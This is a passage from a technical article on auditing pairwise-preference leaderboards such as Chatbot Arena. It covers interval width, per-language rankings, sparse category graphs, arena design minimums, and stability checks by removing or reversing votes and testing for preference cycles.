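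On a list of 50 models, two or three of the 95% intervals will miss the true score on average, so the intervals are too narrow to cover all 50 scores at once. Intervals that treat all votes as independent are also too narrow if the same people vote repeatedly. With five votes per person and a correlation of 0.2 between each person's votes, they should be about a third wider.

The spread also leaves out every error that more votes would not reduce. In the example with the two copies, further battles would narrow the intervals around a false gap of 44 points. More votes also would not correct errors from an unrepresentative mix of users or from pairs that the Bradley–Terry model fits badly. The spread does not show whether removing a handful of votes would change the leader, either.

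### Rankings by language and task

A single ranking also averages over users who want different things. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* examined this using the same dataset of 140,000 Arena conversations as Haghtalab and colleagues, which LMArena describes in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. The analysis used 89,193 decisive votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages.

The researchers fitted a separate ranking to each language, language family, task and combination that had at least 50 votes. This produced 388 rankings in addition to the global one. They then looked for a small portfolio of rankings that together cover most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a chosen probability, such as 65%.

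In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. The paper concludes that most users belong to one of five preference clusters. With the 65% requirement, the five rankings came from votes in Thai and from votes on creativity in Dutch, mathematics in Japanese, code in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian.

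The coverage figures do not establish that such clusters exist, because two opposite rankings can cover every vote even if everyone chose by flipping a coin. If a ranking gives the higher model in every pair at least a 65% chance of winning, it covers every vote that agrees with its order, and the reverse ranking covers the rest. The study also measured coverage on the same votes it had used to fit the rankings.

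Small groups can easily have gaps this large. Connecting 52 models takes at least 51 pairwise comparisons, so a group with 50 votes cannot connect them all. In the study's example, creative writing in Italian, one version of Llama 4 had beaten GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 had beaten an Amazon model. The fit ranked all four models, although no one had compared either model in the first pair with either model in the second.

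The study also reports that 72% of decisive votes cancel out because another user voted the opposite way on the same pair. This corresponds to an average majority of 64%, and even users with identical tastes could split that way if the models were closely matched.

The evidence that language matters is stronger. Rankings by language had much wider gaps than rankings by task, hour or random groups of votes, although small groups also widen the gaps. The top five models in the global ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average between language families. Grok 4, third overall, came last of the 52 models in the ranking for the family that includes Arabic and Hausa. A fair test would be to fit each language's ranking on some of its votes, predict the rest, and compare the results with those from random groups of the same size.

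The study had no voter identities, so it could not determine whether each person's votes were consistent. The method of Haghtalab and colleagues would also require voter identities.

### How categories thin the graph

Splitting votes by category leaves the same number of models but fewer votes for each pair. The table is based on spreading the study's 89,193 votes evenly over the 1,326 pairs of models and then keeping only a random share of them. The second row uses 5.5%, Arena's figure for the share of prompts in its Expert category.

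| Share of votes in the category | Votes per model | Votes per pair | Pairs with no votes | Standard error of a score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,430 | 67 | 0% | 8 Elo points |
| 5.5% | 189 | 3.7 | 2% | 35 Elo points |
| 1% | 34 | 0.7 | 51% | 83 Elo points |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.07 | 94% | Usually no finite scores |

Real categories have fewer votes than this for some models, because battles are not spread evenly and categories grow at different times. A model that left the arena before Russian prompts became common has few votes in Russian, even if it has many overall.

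Reweighting makes scores in small categories less stable. If one pair of models has a single vote and another has 20, the single vote gets 20 times the weight of each of the 20. It is better to pull a small category's scores towards the overall ranking unless its own votes clearly support a different one, as the HUMAINE leaderboard did for groups of raters.

### A minimum specification for a new arena

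These minimums suit an arena with about 100 active models:

| Part of the design | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Votes per model | 1,000 for a provisional score and 3,000 for a settled one |
| Votes per model in a category | 500 before the category gets its own ranking |
| Links per model | Ten opponents, none of which supplies more than a fifth of the votes |
| Random pairing | Half of each model's battles against opponents drawn with equal chances |
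| Overlap over time | Ten anchor models that stay for at least a year, with 500 votes each per quarter |

If two evenly matched models have 1,000 votes each, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their ratings is about 30 Elo points. The margin falls to 18 points with 3,000 votes each and to 10 with about 9,300. Rating models by category also takes many votes, because a model needs about 9,100 overall to collect 500 in a category that contains 5.5% of prompts. A new arena should therefore begin with a few broad categories, or invite users who will write the prompts it lacks.

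Ten opponents is about twice the number at which a random graph of 100 models becomes connected. Random pairing usually gives a new model far more opponents than that, since 500 battles include about five against each of the other 99 models. The operator can use the remaining battles for close matches or new models. The limit of a fifth prevents one faulty or unusual opponent from determining a new model's rank.

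The anchors make it possible to compare models that voters never see side by side. If two quarters share only the ten anchors, the link between them has a standard error of about 7 Elo points, compared with 15 if they share only two. The anchors should range from weak to strong and include open-weight models, which the operator can keep running unchanged after a developer closes its service. If the anchors' scores shift relative to one another, the prompts or the voters have probably changed, and the operator should fit recent votes separately.

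Each new model should also face several models that are due to retire, since these matches link the scores of older and newer models. Arena reports that the average score of its top five text models rose from just over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. A 500-point gap implies that the later models would beat the earlier ones 95% of the time. If the earlier models left before the later ones arrived, that estimate depends entirely on comparisons with models in between. If each of ten such links overstated the difference by 5 points, the gap would be 50 points too large.

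For every vote, the arena should publish the two models, the result, the date, the language, the prompt's categories, a random code for the user and the probability of selecting that pair. For every model it tests, including variants that developers withdraw, it should publish the dates of the first and last battle, the number of votes and the final score. It should also publish a table of votes per pair for each category and mark the pairs that have none.

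Arena has released the full history of its published leaderboards, so anyone can trace how a score changed. To check the reason for the change, they also need the votes behind the score. The prompts and answers can stay private, because these coverage checks don't use their text.

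## Checking a finished data set for bias and instability

Most people who use preference data did not design its collection. They receive a file of comparisons or a published ranking and have to decide how far to trust it. The checks below first establish what can be concluded from the data, then test for instability and finally for bias. They require the two candidates, the result and a rater code for every comparison. They also assume that the comparisons link all the candidates, because scores from unconnected groups have no common scale.

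### Bound what the missing judgements could change

Suppose 30% of a population judged a response and 60% of them favoured it. These supporters make up 18% of the population. If nobody else would favour the response, its support is 18%, and if everyone else would, it is 88%. In general, if a share c of the population judged a response and a share p of them favoured it, its support lies between

c × p and c × p + (1 − c).

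The width of this range is the share of people who gave no judgement, so more labels from the same people do not narrow it. An auditor can also calculate the tipping point. Here the response has majority support if at least 46% of the people who did not judge it would favour it. The auditor can then ask whether support among those people could plausibly differ by 14 percentage points from support among the people who did judge it.

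For rankings, the same reasoning leads to possible and necessary winners. *Computing the Extremal Possible Ranks with Incomplete Preferences* (Imber and Kimelfeld, 2020) defines a completion as an extension of every partial ballot to a full ranking. A possible winner wins in at least one completion, and a necessary winner wins in all of them.

| Raters | What they reported |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, then B, then C |
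| 2 | B, then A, then C |
| 1 | C, then A, then B |
| 3 | B above C, with no judgement of A |

The seven complete rankings give A 11 points, B 8 and C 2. If the other three raters ranked A first and B second, A would win by 17 to 11. If they ranked B first and A last, B would win by 14 to 11. So A and B are possible winners, C is not, and there is no necessary winner. With only one other rater instead of three, A would beat B by at least 11 to 10 and be a necessary winner.

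A developer may still have to pick a response. *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* (Lu and Boutilier, 2011) proposes the minimax-regret choice, which is the response with the smallest maximum regret. A response's maximum regret is the largest number of points by which it could fall short of the winner in any completion. It is 3 for A, 6 for B and 15 for C, so the minimax-regret choice is A. Dividing 3 by 20, as for Borda scores earlier, shows that A's average win rate would be at most 15 percentage points below the winner's.

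A maximum regret of zero means that the response has the top score, perhaps jointly, in every completion. However, the minimax-regret choice does not have to be a possible winner. Lu and Boutilier give an example that works with five raters, each of whom gives one point to each of their top two responses. One rater's top two are A and B, and another's are C and B. The other three each rank either A or C first and B low, but their ballots do not show which of the two is first. B therefore has exactly two points. Either A or C must get at least two points from the last three raters, for a total of at least three, so B cannot win. But B still has the lowest maximum regret, because it can be at most two points below the top score, while A or C could be three below.

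Computing regret is also easier than finding the possible winners. For Borda, a program considers each rival in turn and fills in every ballot to favour that rival as much as possible, which takes time proportional to the number of raters times the cube of the number of candidates. Dey and Misra (2016), in *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information that makes Finding Possible Winners Hard*, prove that finding possible winners is NP-complete for some voting rules even if every ballot leaves only one pair undecided. No known algorithm is therefore fast on all large cases, though the problem is manageable with a handful of candidates.

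When maximum regret is large, it can also be used to choose which judgements to collect next. *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2020) uses the current choice and the rival that could beat it by the most to decide which raters to ask and what to ask them. In the example with ten raters, the designer would ask the last three to compare A with B. If even one of them prefers A, B can no longer overtake it, and A's maximum regret falls to zero. However, someone who controls which preferences are collected can influence the result. *Manipulative Elicitation* (2017) treats this as a form of attack on an election.

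Sparse data nearly always fail this check. In CoVal, the average prompt has judgements from about 17 of some 1,000 participants, so the bounds for the whole pool are 98 percentage points wide. A narrower range requires an assumption about the missing judgements. Bentert and Skowron contrast the worst-case approach with methods that treat missing preferences as uniformly distributed or as similar to the observed ones. Assuming similarity is reasonable if the designer assigned items at random and raters completed them. If not, the auditor should calculate the bounds separately for each group of raters. If a group never judged a certain kind of pair, its range for that kind is 0% to 100%, even if the overall range looks acceptable.

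The bounds assume that the recorded judgements are correct and the list of candidates is complete, so they cannot reveal careless answers or a good response that no rater saw.

### Resample whole raters

The usual way to measure the uncertainty of a ranking is the bootstrap. A program draws labels at random from the data, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, then fits the scores again. It repeats both steps perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each score form its 95% confidence interval.

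This treats every label as independent. To account for differences between raters, the program should draw raters instead of individual labels and include all the labels from each rater it draws. Each rater's labels then count as many times as that rater is drawn, which may be zero.

In the earlier example, ten people each judged a hundred similar pairs. Resampling labels gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, but resampling people gives 14, because there are only ten independent opinions. When each rater gives k labels with a correlation of ρ, the interval is about √(1 + (k − 1) × ρ) times as wide as the one from the earlier formula for independent labels.

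Even a weak correlation among labels from the same person matters when each person gives many labels. MT-bench, a test of chatbots on 80 multi-turn questions, has 3,355 human labels from 58 people, or about 58 each. A correlation of 0.02 would make the confidence intervals 1.5 times as wide, and one of 0.2 would make them 3.5 times as wide.

An auditor should report how often each candidate comes first in the resamples, and an interval for the difference between the top two. A leader that comes first in only 60% of resamples is not clearly ahead. The auditor should also remove each prolific rater in turn. If the leader changes, the ranking depends on that one person. If some resamples leave a candidate without a finite score, too few people have judged it.

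If several people judged the same prompts, an unusual prompt can affect many labels at once, so the auditor should resample prompts too. With fewer than about 20 raters, the bootstrap becomes unreliable. If the file has no rater codes, the best substitute is to widen the intervals using a plausible value of ρ.

Every resample comes from the same people and the same assignment of pairs. If one group judged a against b and another judged b against c, as in the example where b lost every comparison, b will also lose in every resample. The interval will then be narrow even though the ranking is wrong.

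### Remove the most influential labels

A ranking can also depend on a few particular labels. Trying every possible set of labels to remove would take far too long, so Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, use an approximation to find promising sets:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the data.
2. Take the pair of models with the smallest score gap between one at the top and one outside it.
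3. Estimate how much removing each label would change the gap between them.
4. Remove the labels that most support the current order, up to a chosen limit.
5. Fit the model again and check whether the order has changed. If it has not, move on to the next closest pair.

For models i and j, removing one label changes the score gap by approximately

−(y − p) × (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ H⁻¹ x.

Here y is 1 if the first model in the comparison won and 0 if it lost, and p is the fitted probability that it would win. The vector x has a 1 for the first model, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere, and eᵢ − eⱼ is the corresponding vector for models i and j. H is the graph Laplacian with each comparison weighted by p(1 − p).

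The factor y − p makes surprising results influential. If a model has a 95% chance of winning a comparison, the factor is 0.05 for a win and −0.95 for a loss, so a loss has 19 times the influence of a win. In the two most influential votes in the Chatbot Arena data, a leading GPT-4 model lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Removing these two votes moved the GPT-4 model from second place to first. One prompt was about making Python packages, and the other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. GPT-5.1 judged the GPT-4 answer clearly better in both cases.

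The table shows how many labels Huang and colleagues had to remove to change the leader. The last column gives the number they had to remove to change which models share first place under interval-based ranks (the best places in Arena's rank spread).

| Data set | Judges | Labels removed | Share of data | Labels removed, interval-based ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 29 |
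| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% | not tested |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% | 40 |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.2% | not tested |
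| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% | 92 |

Search Arena needs fewer removals under interval-based ranks because a model can join the group in first place without overtaking the leader.

Nearly tied models should swap places easily, and the evidence supports this. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the human votes from Chatbot Arena, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 runs. A random removal of this size typically shifts a score difference by a tenth of its standard error, so losing the lead in 23% of runs implies that the lead was less than a tenth of a standard error. The top two models were practically tied, and someone choosing between them would lose little either way.

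Huang and colleagues also tested the leader against more distant rivals. Without the second-place model, changing the leader took 38 removals, and without the models in second to fifth place it took 63. These numbers look small, but so does the number needed to erase a statistically clear lead. If two models meet n times and one leads by two standard errors, its wins exceed its losses by about 2√n. Removing that many wins produces a tie:

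| Direct comparisons | Removals that erase a lead of two standard errors | Share of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

The share falls as the data set grows, so a tiny percentage is not in itself a sign of a poor ranking, and small data sets look more stable. The difference in size between MT-bench and Chatbot Arena would make MT-bench's share for human judges about four times as large, but it is nearly 800 times as large. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's expert judges and carefully designed questions made its ranking more stable. But MT-bench also has only six models, which may be further apart in performance, and the study does not separate these explanations.

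*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extends the method to adding votes, reversing votes and removing whole models. On the same Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes or adding nine changed which model ranked first. Reversing a vote usually has about twice the effect of removing one, because it takes away a win and adds a loss. On MT-bench, for example, 46 reversals had the same effect as 92 removals.

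Their search found a set of five votes whose removal changes the leader of Chatbot Arena, while Huang and colleagues had found a set of only two. Both teams confirmed the change by refitting the scores, but neither method is certain to find the smallest set. Several labels can have a large effect together even if none appears influential alone, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that a ranking is stable.

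Oyarhoseini and colleagues also counted how many changes it takes to put the lower of two neighbouring models so far ahead that their confidence intervals don't overlap. This took 13 times as many changes on average as swapping their order. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, it took 19 removals instead of two.

The result is bad if the leader changes after far fewer removals than it would take to overturn a lead of two standard errors. The auditor should then read the influential comparisons, since they may contain recording errors or spam, but should not delete them just because they are surprising, as this would favour whichever candidate the majority already prefers. Oyarhoseini and colleagues recommend cautious reporting, targeted collection or a delayed update, and do not treat fragility as evidence that the data are invalid. A stable ranking can still be wrong,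 because removing a few labels will not change the ranking if every rater shares the same bias.

### Refit with other pair weights and candidates

An auditor can test whether the distribution of pairs has affected the ranking by fitting the scores with each comparison weighted equally, then with each pair weighted equally, and then with weights that match the intended use.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example in which every majority supports the order A, B, C. In one version, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, so a Bradley–Terry fit puts B first. If raters compare A with B at least one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit puts A first. Removing C also puts A first, because A beats B directly.

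Removing each candidate in turn and refitting the rest is therefore also worthwhile. Oyarhoseini and colleagues did this for the most influential model in each of seven data sets. On Chatbot Arena, removing that model, which took part in 6.2% of the votes, changed the positions of 28 other models by up to ten places. On MT-bench, removing a model involved in 30% of the comparisons changed no positions. The auditor should also merge groups of near-duplicates, since removing only one member of a group may have little effect.

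Some movement in the ranking is normal, because removing data or giving rare pairs more weight makes the scores noisier. A reversal matters if the two candidates were more than two standard errors apart and the new fit puts them clearly in the opposite order. In that case, the order depends on the choice of pairs or candidates as well as on the raters. The auditor should choose the pair distribution and candidate list that match the ranking's purpose before looking at the results, then report how the order changes under the alternatives.

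Retraining a large reward model for every set of weights would take a lot of compute. It takes less compute to keep the model's internal features fixed, refit only the last layer and compare the scores on a fixed set of responses. This test will miss any changes that retraining would make to the features.

None of these fits can make up for pairs that nobody compared or for an unrepresentative pool of raters.

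### Measure what no single score can fit

Refitting shows the effect of conflicting comparisons, but we can also measure the size of the conflict directly. For each pair, the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who chose the first candidate. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two candidates' scores, so the differences around a cycle from A to B to C and back to A must add up to zero.

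In Xing's example, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A. They add up to 2.0 rather than 0, so no set of scores can reproduce all three win rates. The majorities still form a consistent order, so looking for majority cycles would miss the problem.

An auditor can summarise a large data set by using weighted least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to the observed log-odds, with each pair weighted by its share of the comparisons. The residuals are the cyclic part of the data. In the example, the best fit with equal weights leaves a residual of 2/3 on each pair. The squared residuals sum to 1.33 and the squared log-odds to 4.32, so the cyclic share is 31%.

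Random variation in votes also produces cycles. To allow for this, the auditor fits a Bradley–Terry model, uses it to simulate the same number of votes on each pair, and calculates the cyclic share of the simulated data. Repeating the simulation shows how large the share would be if a single score per candidate were enough to describe the preferences.

Xing applied the test to the same 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes that Huang and colleagues used. After removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, the largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in 2,000 simulations. Only 0.8% of the simulations reached 4.2%. The result was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each model (p = 0.06).

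The excess is real but small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that giving each model a single score loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, even when the scores are the best possible. For evenly matched models, this corresponds to a typical error of about two percentage points in the predicted win rate, or 15 Elo points. An error of that size could change the order of models with close scores, but it would hardly affect models that are far apart.

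Xing's explanation for such cycles is limited attention. The model assumes that the log-odds for a pair equal

η + β × (difference in value),

where the difference is the one a rater would see after careful thought, β measures how much attention the pair receives, and η is a habit such as favouring the first answer. A comparison can be close to 50% because the responses are equally good, or because one contains a serious error that few raters notice. If β varies between pairs, the log-odds usually stop adding up to zero around a cycle. In the example, A is better than B by as much as B is better than C, but raters notice the difference between B and C five times as strongly.

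Attention may not be the cause of the Chatbot Arena result, because pooling people with different tastes, or prompts on different subjects, can also create cycles. Xing found the largest excess on coding prompts, where checking an answer takes the most effort, but there were too few votes to compare subjects reliably. An auditor with enough data can repeat the test within each task and group of raters. If the cycles disappear, pooling probably caused them.

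A low cyclic share can be misleading. Some biases add to an answer's score without creating cycles, as when raters give every long answer the same bonus. The test also requires a comparison graph that contains cycles. A star or chain has none, so its cyclic share is always zero, however much raters disagree.

More comparisons of the same kind cannot separate value, attention and habit, because many combinations of the three predict the same choices. Lower attention (a lower β) also makes each label less informative. Halving β roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which of two similar responses is better. Giving raters more time or help with checking facts may therefore be more effective than collecting more labels.

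Response times can help measure the strength of preferences, and they can also provide some of the missing information. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The choices revealed almost nothing about how much closer one bar was, but the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds, when the bars were equally close, to 1.4 seconds, when the difference was largest.

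### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Missing judgements could reverse the result | Have randomly chosen raters compare the leading candidate with the rival that could beat it by most |
| A group of raters never judged some kinds of pair | Collect those judgements from that group |
| Intervals widen sharply when whole raters are resampled | Recruit more raters instead of taking more labels from the same ones |
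| Removing a few labels changes the leader | Report a tie, or collect more comparisons among the top candidates |
| The order depends on pair weights or the list of candidates | Choose both to match the intended use, report them, and add comparisons for rare pairs |
| The cyclic share is clearly larger than in simulations | Fit tasks and groups separately, and publish the win rates of important pairs alongside the scores |
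| Raters split evenly on pairs with a known serious error | Give them more time or help with checking, then repeat those comparisons |
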